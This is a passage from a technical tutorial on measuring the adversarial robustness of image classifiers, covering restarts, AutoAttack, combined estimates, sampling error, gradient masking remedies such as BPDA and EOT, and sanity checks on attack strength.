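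- One other class, chosen at random, gets a weight of −0.8 or 0.8, according to its sign.
- The remaining C − 2 classes get uniform random weights between −1 and 1, as in ODI.

If the signs for the cat picture were negative for "cat" and positive for "ship", a later restart might use w = (−0.3, 0.6, 0.8). The bias makes useful directions more likely, and the random weights keep the starting points varied. In the restart model, pᵢ changes after the first run, so the formula with a single pᵢ per image no longer applies, but the attack estimate is still a valid upper bound.

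The full attack, Adaptive AutoAttack, also tries to avoid using most of its budget on robust images. As each restart begins, it ranks the images by margin loss and stops attacking those with the lowest values, discarding a larger share each time. This relies on a pattern seen in 2,000-step attacks on five models, where the images that eventually broke moved steadily up the ranking. An image might be in the top 60% after 100 steps and later in the top 5% or higher. A discarded image counts as unbroken, so discarding can make the estimate too high but never too low. The attack may wrongly discard vulnerable images whose loss stays low until a run happens to start in the right place, as in Mosbach and colleagues' histograms.

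Liu and colleagues tested the attack on nearly 50 defended models and report lower estimates of robust accuracy than existing methods for every model, with about a tenth of the iterations on average. The attack also won a 2021 competition with 1,681 teams. It uses both the learned directions and the discarding, so these results do not show how much the directions contribute alone.

### Varying the path instead of the start

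An attack can also explore more widely within a single run. Antoniou and colleagues tested alternating losses, which change the objective partway through, while Yamamura and colleagues' conjugate gradient attack changes the direction of each step. Their first run always starts at the centre of the allowed set, so a lucky starting point does not explain that run's advantage over Auto-PGD.

With the margin loss, the leading wrong class changed at least once during the conjugate gradient attack on 42.47% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 1.36% for Auto-PGD. These switches seem to account for most of the conjugate gradient attack's extra successes. The two attacks finished with different leading wrong classes on only 6% of the images where both succeeded, but on 96% of those where only the conjugate gradient attack did.

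Yamamura and colleagues also measured how spread out the search was. To compute their diversity index, they take the last ten images the attack visited and link any two within a distance θ of each other. They then calculate 1 minus the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of the same image are also neighbours of each other. The index is the average of this value over all θ from zero to the width of the allowed set, and it is higher when the images are less tightly grouped. On the models they examined, the conjugate gradient attack had a higher index than Auto-PGD, particularly early in the run when the steps were large.

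To find out when the wider search mattered, they switched between the two kinds of step partway through attacks on the Ding model, with five restarts each time.

| Early steps | Later steps | Switch when the step size falls to | Attack estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | Conjugate gradient | no switch | 44.23% |
| Conjugate gradient | Gradient | ε | 44.23% |
| Gradient | Conjugate gradient | ε | 49.15% |
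| Gradient | Conjugate gradient | ε/2 | 50.30% |
| Gradient | Gradient | no switch | 50.33% |

The step size starts at 2ε, so the second attack used conjugate gradient steps only until the first halving. It still matched the full conjugate gradient attack. Attacks that started with ordinary gradient steps recovered little or none of the difference afterwards. On this model, the early part of the run, which is also the part that ODI changes, largely determined which adversarial examples the attack could reach.

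## Combining attacks into one reported figure

Different attacks often break different images, so an evaluator who wants a tight bound usually runs several and combines their results into one number. As with restarts, an image counts as broken if any run of any attack breaks it.

combined estimate = (1/n) · (number of test images that the classifier labels correctly in every run of every attack)

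Suppose a classifier labels five unaltered images correctly. The evaluator runs attack A twice and attack B once.

| Image | Attack A, first run | Attack A, second run | Attack B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| 2 | broken | survives | broken | broken |
| 3 | survives | broken | survives | broken |
| 4 | survives | survives | broken | broken |
| 5 | survives | survives | survives | survives |
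| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Averaging the three runs gives 53%, and taking the lowest gives 40%. Both are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but they are needlessly loose, because the evaluator already has adversarial examples for four of the five images. The combined estimate can never exceed the lowest single-run accuracy or the average, because an image that survives every run also survives the strongest one.

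Published accuracies alone don't determine the combined estimate. If one attack leaves 60% of the images unbroken and another leaves 40%, the two together might leave anything from 0% to 40%, depending on how many images both attacks break. To compute the combined figure, the evaluator has to record the outcome of each attack on each image.

Averages are still useful for measuring how well a typical run performs. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) studies image models with differential attention, a mechanism that subtracts one attention map from another to suppress irrelevant detail. Its main results average the attack success rate over several runs of PGD. When the researchers later ran PGD from three random starting points per input, the success rates rose on every dataset, as expected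 when an attack has more chances. Models with differential attention remained at least as vulnerable as those with ordinary attention at small radii. The averages had therefore compared the two kinds of model correctly but understated how vulnerable both were.

The recent paper *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* also uses the looser rule, defining its worst case as the minimum accuracy across a set of attacks. Taken literally, this definition ignores the weaker attacks' successes on images that the strongest attack missed.

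The combined rule must change for classifiers with a random component. If such a classifier mislabels an image 5% of the time by chance, it has a 64% chance of making at least one error in 20 evaluations, so counting any error would make it look far too weak. Croce and Hein instead choose, for each image, the attack that does best on average over five evaluations. They report the mean accuracy and its standard deviation.

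### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to let evaluators apply the combined rule without tuning anything. It contains two versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size, and two attacks that work differently.

| Attack | Budget per image | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | one run of 100 steps | any wrong class within ε |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | nine runs of 100 steps | a chosen wrong class within ε |
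| Targeted FAB | nine runs of 100 steps | the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class |
| Square Attack | one run of 5,000 queries | any wrong class within ε, without gradients |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image.

The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack searches for the nearest adversarial example instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius. At each step it approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface and computes a small change that would cross it. The image counts as broken if the final change is no larger than ε. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much time and memory with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the true class and one target, so the time and memory needed per run do not grow with the number of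 classes.

Square Attack uses only the classifier's scores, so uninformative gradients don't affect it. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps a change if it brings the classifier closer to an error. On most models with informative gradients, it is much weaker than the other three attacks.

Croce and Hein combine such different methods because on some models one attack fails badly while another works, and because even attacks that give similar robust accuracy overall may succeed on different images. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, estimated with each attack and with the whole ensemble.

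| Dataset and model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carmon | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| CIFAR-10, Madry | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10, Kim and Wang | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 | 34.22 |
| CIFAR-10, Wang and Zhang (second model) | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
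| MNIST, Madry | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

FAB was the strongest single attack on the second Wang and Zhang model, but the other attacks broke another 217 of the 10,000 test images. On the Carmon model, the combination broke only one more image than the targeted DLR attack alone. A weak attack can still be worth including. Square Attack did worst on all four CIFAR-10 models except Wang and Zhang's, but it was the best of the four attacks on the MNIST model.

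Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 trained for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2. It gave a lower estimate of robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, which may explain small differences but not reductions this large.

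The exception was a CIFAR-10 model by Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack reported a robust accuracy of 52.84% and the original paper 52.81%. The original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image. AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks use at most 1,900 in total.

Of the attacks in AutoAttack, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss beat the published figure on 45 of the 49 models, FAB on 39, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on 21, and Square Attack on 17, including all nine MNIST models. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

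### Two models under successive attacks

Researchers have tested many attacks on two of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, so we can follow how the estimates for a fixed model changed over time. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.3 on MNIST. The step counts are the maximum number of gradient steps per image, calculated as steps per run multiplied by the number of runs.

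| Attack | CIFAR-10 estimate | Steps | MNIST estimate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure that Croce and Hein list as originally reported | 47.04 | not given | 89.62 | 5,000 |
| Small PGD attack, tuned by Gowal and colleagues | 45.18 | 200 | 89.03 | 5,000 |
| Large PGD attack, tuned by Gowal and colleagues | 44.51 | 180,000 | 88.21 | 1,800,000 |
| MultiTargeted | 44.05 | 180,000 | 88.43 | 1,800,000 |
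| MultiTargeted plus margin loss | 44.03 | 200,000 | 88.36 | 2,000,000 |
| Previous three attacks combined | 44.03 | 560,000 | 88.18 | 5,600,000 |
| AutoAttack | 44.04 | 1,900, plus 5,000 queries | 88.50 | 1,900, plus 5,000 queries |
| PGD with tuned ODI starts | 44.00 | 3,000 | 88.13 | 1,000,000 |

The figures of 44.03% and 88.36%, usually credited to MultiTargeted, come from a version that Gowal and colleagues extended with runs on the ordinary margin loss. For ten classes, the extended version uses ten losses instead of nine, so it needs about 11% more computation. Tashiro and colleagues list these results with the step counts of the nine-loss version. AutoAttack's step count is not strictly comparable with the others either, because a step of FAB takes more computation than a step of PGD.

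On CIFAR-10, the last five estimates differ by at most 0.05 percentage points, or five images in 10,000. Attacks with different losses and starting points have almost stopped finding new failures, so the lowest estimate is less likely to be far too high, though it still could be. AutoAttack came within four images of that estimate. Plain PGD used nearly 100 times as many gradient steps and remained 51 images above it.

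The MNIST results have converged less. AutoAttack's estimate is still 37 images above the lowest one, and the attack that reached 88.13% needed up to a million steps per image. Gowal and colleagues' combination of three attacks broke three more images than the best of them alone.

The ODI figures are averages over three trials, which is the right way to measure a typical attack of that size. Counting an image as broken if any trial broke it would give an estimate of robust accuracy at least as low, and also counting images broken by AutoAttack or MultiTargeted might lower it further. The lowest number in such a table is therefore rarely the tightest upper bound the existing attacks could give.

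### Running the cheap attacks first

One adversarial example is enough to show that the classifier is not robust on an image. An evaluation can therefore save compute by first removing the images the classifier already gets wrong, then running a fast attack on the rest, and passing only the images that are still classified correctly to the next attack. The AutoAttack code works this way.

The Madry CIFAR-10 model shows how much computation this saves. It labels 8,714 of the 10,000 unaltered test images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy leaves 4,475 of those still correctly labeled, and adding the targeted DLR attack leaves at most 4,428. If every attack used its full budget on each image it received, the computation required would be as follows.

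| Stage | Images attacked | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 8,714 | 0.87 million |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 4,475 | 4.03 million |
| Targeted FAB | at most 4,428 | at most 3.99 million |

The total is at most 8.9 million steps, compared with 16.6 million if all three attacks ran on every correctly classified image. Square Attack would need at most 22 million queries instead of 44 million. Starting with the targeted DLR attack would increase the two Auto-PGD stages from 4.9 to 8.3 million steps, because the attack that takes more steps per image would run on all the easy images.

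The order in which the attacks run does not affect the combined estimate, as long as each attack's result on an image does not depend on when it runs. But the last attack runs only on images that the others could not break, so its success rate there does not show how strong it is on the full test set. Comparing the attacks requires running each of them on every image.

### Attack weakness and sampling error

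An attack estimate can be wrong in two unrelated ways. Weak attacks make it too high for the images tested, and only more or better attacks can reduce this error. Sampling error arises when the evaluator uses those images to draw conclusions about new ones. It can make the estimate too high or too low, and only more images can reduce it.

For n randomly chosen images and an estimate p, the usual 95% interval extends about

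1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n )

on either side. At p = 50% this is ±3.1 points for 1,000 images and ±1.0 for 10,000. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images for ImageNet, so their AutoAttack estimate of 27.6% for one model has an interval of about ±2.8 points. The interval describes the accuracy that the same attack would leave on new images, not their robust accuracy.

When two attacks run on the same model and images, the difference between their results on those images has no sampling error. The four-image gap between AutoAttack and tuned ODI on CIFAR-10 is therefore real for the images tested, even though it is much smaller than the interval of about one point around either estimate.

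Comparing two models on the same images also gives a more precise result than the separate intervals suggest, because only images with different outcomes on the two models contribute to the uncertainty. Suppose 530 of 1,000 images survive the attacks on one model and 500 on the other. If 80 images survive only on the first and 50 only on the second, the 95% interval for the three-point difference is about ±2.2 points. Treating the two results as independent would give ±4.4 points, an interval that includes zero. A reader needs the results for individual images to calculate the narrower interval.

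### Leaderboards, benchmarks and shortened runs

RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, makes evaluations comparable by running AutoAttack with the same settings on every model. It accepts only models that in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, make deterministic predictions, and don't run an optimisation loop at prediction time. It excludes other models because they can defeat standard attacks without being robust. If an attack designed for a particular model gives a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, RobustBench can list the lower figure.

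Even with these rules, small gaps between models may not hold up in another evaluation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists a model by Xu as first on the ImageNet leaderboard. In the paper's own evaluation, that model scored 58.3%, while an ImageNet model by Amini, ranked sixth on RobustBench, scored 58.5%. The difference is ten images out of 5,000, so the choice of images could easily account for it.

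For these tests, the paper used its shortened AutoAttack, with 40 steps and no FAB. It used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, which doubles the sampling error. Leaving out FAB probably matters little for ordinary adversarially trained models, because the targeted DLR attack usually does better on them. It would matter more for a model like Kim and Wang's, where FAB was the strongest part of AutoAttack.

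The paper argues that its comparisons remain fair because it tests every model with the same shortened attack. This holds only if the shortening weakens the attack equally on all of them. The proposed defence adds a discontinuous step that makes gradients less reliable, so an attack on the defended model might well need more steps than one on the original. The defence's reported gain on Wang's CIFAR-100 model is 0.4 points, or ten of the 2,500 test images. The paper estimates the error from shortening the attack at about 0.5 points, so a modest difference in this error between the two models could remove the gain.

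A test set of a million images makes sampling error small. At 50% accuracy, the 95% interval is ±0.1 percentage points, so attack weakness becomes the main source of error. Xie and colleagues built a test set of this size from a collection of captioned web images and used it to evaluate adversarially trained ImageNet models. If half the images survived, AutoAttack would need about 950 million gradient steps for the survivors alone, which explains the interest in a single attack that is almost as strong as an ensemble.

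AttackBench, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues introduced in 2024, evaluates attacks instead of models. They compared more than 100 implementations in over 800 configurations and gave each the same limit on passes through the network. For each image, they found the smallest successful perturbation from any attack and scored each attack by how close it came to that. Only a few attacks performed consistently well, and bugs kept many implementations from finding better solutions or running at all. Two libraries may implement the same attack differently, so its name alone is not enough to identify the test.

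### Rankings that change with the attack budget

A weak attack can raise some models' scores more than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They kept each encoder fixed, trained a linear classifier on its features, and attacked the resulting model on 994 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks could change each image only within an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25.

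They ran PGD with 10 steps and then with 200, each time using five restarts for each of two step sizes. Going from 10 to 200 steps reduced the share of images that survived the attack from 60.1% to 8.4% for the ViT-B/16 encoder, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16. The share fell by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 encoders. These shares count only correctly classified images, so they are not robust accuracies.

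The survival rate after 10 steps did not predict which encoders would lose most. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The longer attack took 41.03 GPU-hours for the whole group and the shorter one took 2.15, so running the longer attack on every candidate may take too much compute.

Huang and colleagues looked for a better warning sign in the results of the short attack. For each image, they compute the largest fall in the margin that a linear approximation predicts within the allowed set, and use it as a unit of measurement. In these units, λ is the original margin, κ is the amount by which a single gradient step falls short of the prediction, and ρ is the further fall that PGD achieves beyond that single step. They call ρ the drift. The remaining margin is then

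m = λ + κ − 1 − ρ

and the image survives if m is positive.

Suppose the original margin is 3.0 and the linear approximation predicts a fall of 2.0. A single step lowers the margin by 1.6, and ten steps of PGD lower it by 2.4. Then λ = 1.5, κ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.4, which gives m = 0.3, so the attack fails. If 200 steps lower the margin by 3.2, λ and κ stay the same but ρ rises to 0.8, so m falls to −0.1 and the attack succeeds. A large ρ after ten steps suggests that the attack is gaining a lot from following a curved path, so more steps may lower the margin further.

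The median drift after ten steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss in survival. If an evaluator could run the long attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the largest drift would find 11 of the 17 that lost at least 20 points, while choosing those with the highest survival rates would find five. The correlation was similar under ℓ∞ (0.819) and on a separate group of encoders (0.882). However, many of the encoders belong to the same model families, and allowing for this widens the 95% interval for the main correlation to 0.423–0.945.

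The short attack's design may explain part of the collapse. Ten steps at the smaller step size of ε/10 can move an image at most ε, half the width of the ball. The attack also keeps only the final image from each run. It measures the margin against a single rival class, the one with the highest logit on the unaltered image, so an image that the classifier assigns to a third class can count as a survivor. When Huang and colleagues allowed the rival to change, the correlation was still 0.797, so the fixed rival does not explain their main finding.

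These encoders are also very different from the adversarially trained models on which extra PGD steps barely changed the estimate, so the results do not suggest that robust models would lose 50 points under a longer attack. They do show that a shared attack budget can favour some models over others. An evaluator can use drift to decide where to use more computation, but the reported bound still has to come from the strongest attacks run.

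### What to report

Readers can interpret and reproduce an attack estimate only if they know how the evaluator obtained it. A report should state:

- the norm, ε and the scale of the pixel values
- the number of test images, how the evaluator chose them, and whether the percentages include images that the classifier originally got wrong
- the model's ordinary accuracy on the same images
- the loss, number of steps, step-size rule, starting points, restarts and target classes for each attack
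- the software version, and any change to a standard attack such as AutoAttack
- the rule for combining runs, and whether later attacks saw only the survivors of earlier ones
- the treatment of randomness, if the classifier has any
- the sampling interval, kept separate from any estimate of how much the attack may have missed
- the total computation, in gradient steps and queries as well as hours, since hours depend on the hardware

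The reported figure should also come with the outcome for each image and the adversarial examples. Other researchers can then check the examples, add their own successful attacks to the combined estimate, and spend their computing time on the images where no attack has yet succeeded.

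## How an attack fails unnoticed, and the checks that reveal it

A weak attack gives a loose but valid upper bound on robust accuracy. Counting errors that do not qualify as adversarial examples can push the estimate below the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack does not fix this.

### Counts that break the bound

A small difference in ε can let disallowed images into the count of successful attacks. Some papers give the usual CIFAR-10 radius as 8/255, about 0.0314, while others, including *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), use 0.031. If a model is claimed to be robust only up to 0.031, an attack at 8/255 may succeed with images outside that radius.

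Rounding can have the same effect. An attack computes pixel values as decimals, but most image files store whole brightness levels from 0 to 255. A radius of 0.031 is 7.905 levels, so a pixel at level 100 may rise to 107.905. Saving the image rounds this to 108, which is outside the allowed set. With a radius of exactly eight levels, the ends of the pixel's allowed range are whole numbers, so rounding cannot push the pixel outside it, although it can still undo a narrow misclassification.

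Many networks also standardise their input by subtracting a mean from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.25. If the program applies ε = 0.031 to the standardised values, the real limit is 0.031 × 0.25, or about 2/255, and the estimate is valid but loose. If the program instead converts ε to standardised units twice, the real limit is about 32/255, and the estimate is invalid for the stated threat model.

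The remedy is to save the final images and have a separate program measure their distance from the originals, check the range of their pixel values and classify them again. This catches disallowed images but does not reveal adversarial examples that the attack missed.

### Counting errors when the classifier is random

Some classifiers add noise or transform the input at random, so they can give different answers to the same image. Their robust accuracy is the average, over the test images, of the lowest probability of a correct answer under any allowed perturbation. How errors are counted then matters as much as the attack. Suppose an attack has settled on one perturbed image, and the classifier gets it wrong with probability q each time. The table gives the expected accuracy on that image, in per cent, under three counting rules.

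| q | One new run | Failure if any of ten runs is wrong | Failure only if all ten runs are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0 | 59.9 | 100.0 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| 95% | 5.0 | 0.0 | 40.1 |

Counting an input as misclassified if any run produces an error gives a figure below the true accuracy, so it may not be an upper bound. Requiring errors in all ten runs can only overstate accuracy, so the bound stays valid in expectation. Athalye and colleagues applied this stricter rule to a network that randomly drops some of its internal activations, and its accuracy was still below 10% at ε = 0.031.

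Scoring should also use new runs of the classifier. When an attack tries hundreds of images and keeps one that the classifier happened to get wrong, its choice depends partly on chance, and scoring the image on the same run would count a chance error as a success.

Some random classifiers reduce the variation by voting. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that adds noise to an internal layer and takes the majority answer from 100 draws. With two classes, if single draws misclassify an image 40% of the time, the vote would misclassify it only about 2% of the time. An error on one draw therefore does not make the image an adversarial example for the voting classifier, so the evaluator has to score the vote.

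### What makes gradients useless, and the remedies

Gradient masking makes the estimate of robust accuracy too high. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a proof. Seven of them relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within each paper's own threat model.

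An attack can fail because a defence includes a step with no useful derivative. Suppose it rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A value of 0.52 becomes 0.5, and so do slightly larger or smaller values, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves.

The remedy is a differentiable stand-in, which Athalye and colleagues call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence when it computes the output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function when it computes the gradient. If the defence is a preprocessor g that changes the image only slightly, the stand-in can be the identity function:

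∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

In the rounding example, the attack now gets the classifier's gradient at the rounded image. If this gradient is positive and the step size is 0.02, the pixel goes from 0.52 to 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5, and then to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. The loss changes only at the second step. Because the gradients are approximate, the attack often needs more steps than usual. Athalye and colleagues found it important to keep the real defence in the forward pass. Using the stand-in for both passes failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

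Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers built an attack for these discrete inputs, which left a network without adversarial training at 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031. Using a smooth stand-in for the encoding, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 1% at half that radius and to 0% at the full radius. When the network also used adversarial training, accuracy fell from the claimed 80% to 30%, below the 47% they measured for Madry and colleagues' ordinary adversarially trained network. They suggest that training against a weak attack had left the network unprepared for a stronger one.

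Randomness is another cause, because a gradient computed from one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), is to maximise the average loss over the draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attack can estimate it by computing k gradients at the same image and averaging them:

∇E[L] ≈ (1/k) · Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ

Each step then takes k times as much computation, and the sampling error falls in proportion to 1/√k. Ten gradients per step were enough for the network that drops activations at random. Another of the nine defences resizes and pads each image at random. Its designers' strongest attack used a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, overfitted to them, and left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew patterns from the whole distribution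 and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten random trials.

Croce and Hein adapted Auto-PGD to randomized classifiers by averaging 20 gradients per step. They modified Square Attack to accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They left out FAB because it returns images so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can restore the correct label. For one randomized CIFAR-10 defence, they estimated robust accuracy at 26.3%, compared with a published figure of 52.8%.

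Some defences run an optimisation loop that tries to remove the perturbation before classification. Differentiating through the loop multiplies many derivatives together, as in an extremely deep network, so the gradient can also vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues propose a change of variable, x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attack can then search over z and compute gradients without going through the loop.

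A differentiable stand-in can also help with such loops. PixelDefend, which moves each image towards ones to which a generative model assigns higher probability, had a claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10. An attack with a stand-in reduced this to 9%. Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST digit with a similar one from an image generator, was harder to break. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real defence altered them, so the researchers used a stand-in instead, and their attack succeeded on only 45% of images.

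The vanishing cross-entropy gradients of very confident networks have a simpler remedy, which is to compute the loss from the logits.

Gradient-free attacks avoid all these problems by comparing the classifier's outputs on slightly different images. They can work even when nobody has identified the cause of the masking. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) report in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* that their gradient-free attack on ReLU networks gave robust accuracy similar to or much lower than that given by PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Gradient-free attacks usually take more computation, and Carlini and colleagues note that they may need more than 100,000 queries per image. Some use the classifier's scores, which a defence can make uninformative by rounding them. Others need only the predicted label but are slower still.

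### Two failures in the AutoAttack results

Croce and Hein's tests include two CIFAR-10 models on which one of AutoAttack's four attacks failed almost completely while another succeeded. Pang and colleagues (2020) trained one with a loss other than the usual cross-entropy and without adversarial training. The other, by Xiao and colleagues (2020), uses k-winners-take-all, a design that keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

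| Test | Pang | Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 93.52 | 79.28 |
| Figure in the original paper | 31.4 | 52.4 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48 | 39.99 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.00 | 32.34 |
| Targeted FAB | 0.00 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 35.82 | 20.44 |
| AutoAttack | 0.00 | 18.50 |

On the Pang model, the gradients of the logits were useful, but the cross-entropy loss combined them badly. Accuracy under Auto-PGD was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0% with the targeted DLR loss. Targeting accounted for little of the difference, because the untargeted DLR loss had already reduced accuracy to 0.49%. An evaluator who ran only cross-entropy attacks could have increased the number of steps and still reported a highly robust model.

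The Xiao model's gradients were a poor guide for attacks because a tiny change to the image can replace one of the k largest activations with another, which makes the output jump. FAB relies on a nearly flat decision boundary and did not break any images. Square Attack, which doesn't need a smooth function, reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%. With twice as many queries and ten restarts, it reduced robust accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. AutoAttack's estimate of 18.50% was therefore also much too high.

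Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) used gradients to reach a similar result for k-winners-take-all in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. They averaged the loss over 2,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps even though the classifier was not random. They also took more steps and kept the best image from each run. Accuracy on 100 test images fell from 67% with the original attack to 9% with theirs.

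### Accuracy at a very large radius

Several checks can reveal failures like these before a paper reports a figure. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients. Carlini and colleagues give a much longer checklist, which they call neither necessary nor sufficient, because some of the strongest defences do not satisfy every item and a useless defence could pass them all.

A good first check is to raise ε until the correct answer is known in advance. At ε = 0.5 under ℓ∞, an adversary can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. At ε = 1, the allowed set contains every valid image, so robust accuracy is zero for any classifier that ever gives more than one label. If the attack leaves any image correctly classified at ε = 1, it has failed on that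 image.

Accuracy should also never rise as ε grows, because a larger radius allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If it does rise, the evaluator can reuse the adversarial examples from the smaller radius, but should find out why the attack at the larger radius failed to find them.

Pintor and colleagues attacked ten images per model with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Auto-PGD failed on two to five images for each of five defended models from RobustBench, and they concluded that the published evaluations of these models were unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong. On one of the five, the Carmon model, the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack nearly agreed at ε = 8/255. A search may get stuck far from the original image even though it works well nearby. The failures do show a weakness in these attacks on such models.

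Passing this check is weak evidence that an attack works well, because a large allowed set usually contains many adversarial examples and the attack needs to find only one. The check cannot detect when an attack misses the few adversarial examples near the edge of a small set, as PGD did on Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks.

### More steps and restarts

The next check is to double the number of steps and see whether the estimate falls. If it does, the attack had not converged. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of one brightness level, but they mention a case that needed a million. They see little reason to limit an attack to 100 steps, since an adversary who can compute 100 gradients can usually compute 1,000.

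Attacks stopped too early have led to some large overestimates of robust accuracy. In 2019, Pang and colleagues evaluated an ensemble of networks (not the model in the table) with only ten steps of PGD. When Pintor and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images, accuracy was 48% after ten steps and zero after 100.

Pintor and colleagues also propose a way to detect this from a single run. They record the best loss so far at each step and treat the run as incomplete if at least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. For example, if the best margin loss rises from −3.0 to −1.0 during a run, a gain of 0.02 in the last ten steps is enough for the run to count as incomplete.

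A flat curve is much harder to interpret. The attack may have found nearly every vulnerable image, or zero gradients may have kept it from moving at all. Restart curves can also level off long before the attack has found them all.

Comparing PGD with a single signed step helps separate these cases. PGD should do better. If it does worse, its step size or implementation may be at fault, or it may be getting stuck. But PGD can do better than a single step and still be far from the minimum margin.

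### Comparison with gradient-free attacks

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so an attack with useful gradients should normally do better than one without them. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two attacks image by image. There should be very few images that only the gradient-free attack breaks, and each one is a definite failure of the gradient-based attack that the evaluator can investigate.

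The Pang and Xiao models both fail this check. Square Attack's estimate was 54 points below that of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on the Pang model, and about 12 points below that of the best gradient attack on the Xiao model. RobustBench runs the same check automatically and flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square Attack gives a lower estimate than the gradient attacks.

Adversarial examples made on another network provide a similar comparison. In the thermometer encoding paper, examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%, a clear warning that the white-box attack was too weak. Carlini and colleagues suggest making such examples on a model as similar to the defended one as possible, such as the same network with the defence removed.

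The simplest comparison is random sampling. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling at least 100,000 points per image, none of which should be adversarial if the gradient attack found nothing. If one is, the gradient attack can be improved, but random sampling is so weak that finding none is very little evidence that the gradient attack works well.

A warning from any of these comparisons shows that the attack is poor, but the model may still be robust. On an MNIST network by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Square Attack gave a robust accuracy estimate of 93.97%, while the best gradient attack gave 94.88%. The network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, so the gradient attack's estimate was at most 1.56 percentage points too high.

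A model can also pass this comparison when both attacks are weak. On the first of two CIFAR-10 models by Wang and Zhang, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy of 59.09% and Square Attack gave 64.22%. Auto-PGD gave the lower figure, as expected, but AutoAttack reduced the estimate to 29.35%. The comparison is especially unreliable for random classifiers, which Carlini and colleagues identify as the most common obstacle to gradient-free attacks. On a random ensemble by Wang, Shi and Osher, Square Attack lowered accuracy only from 82.39% to 78.61%, while Auto-PGD with averaged gradients and cross-entropy lowered it to 48.81%.

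### The loss during a run

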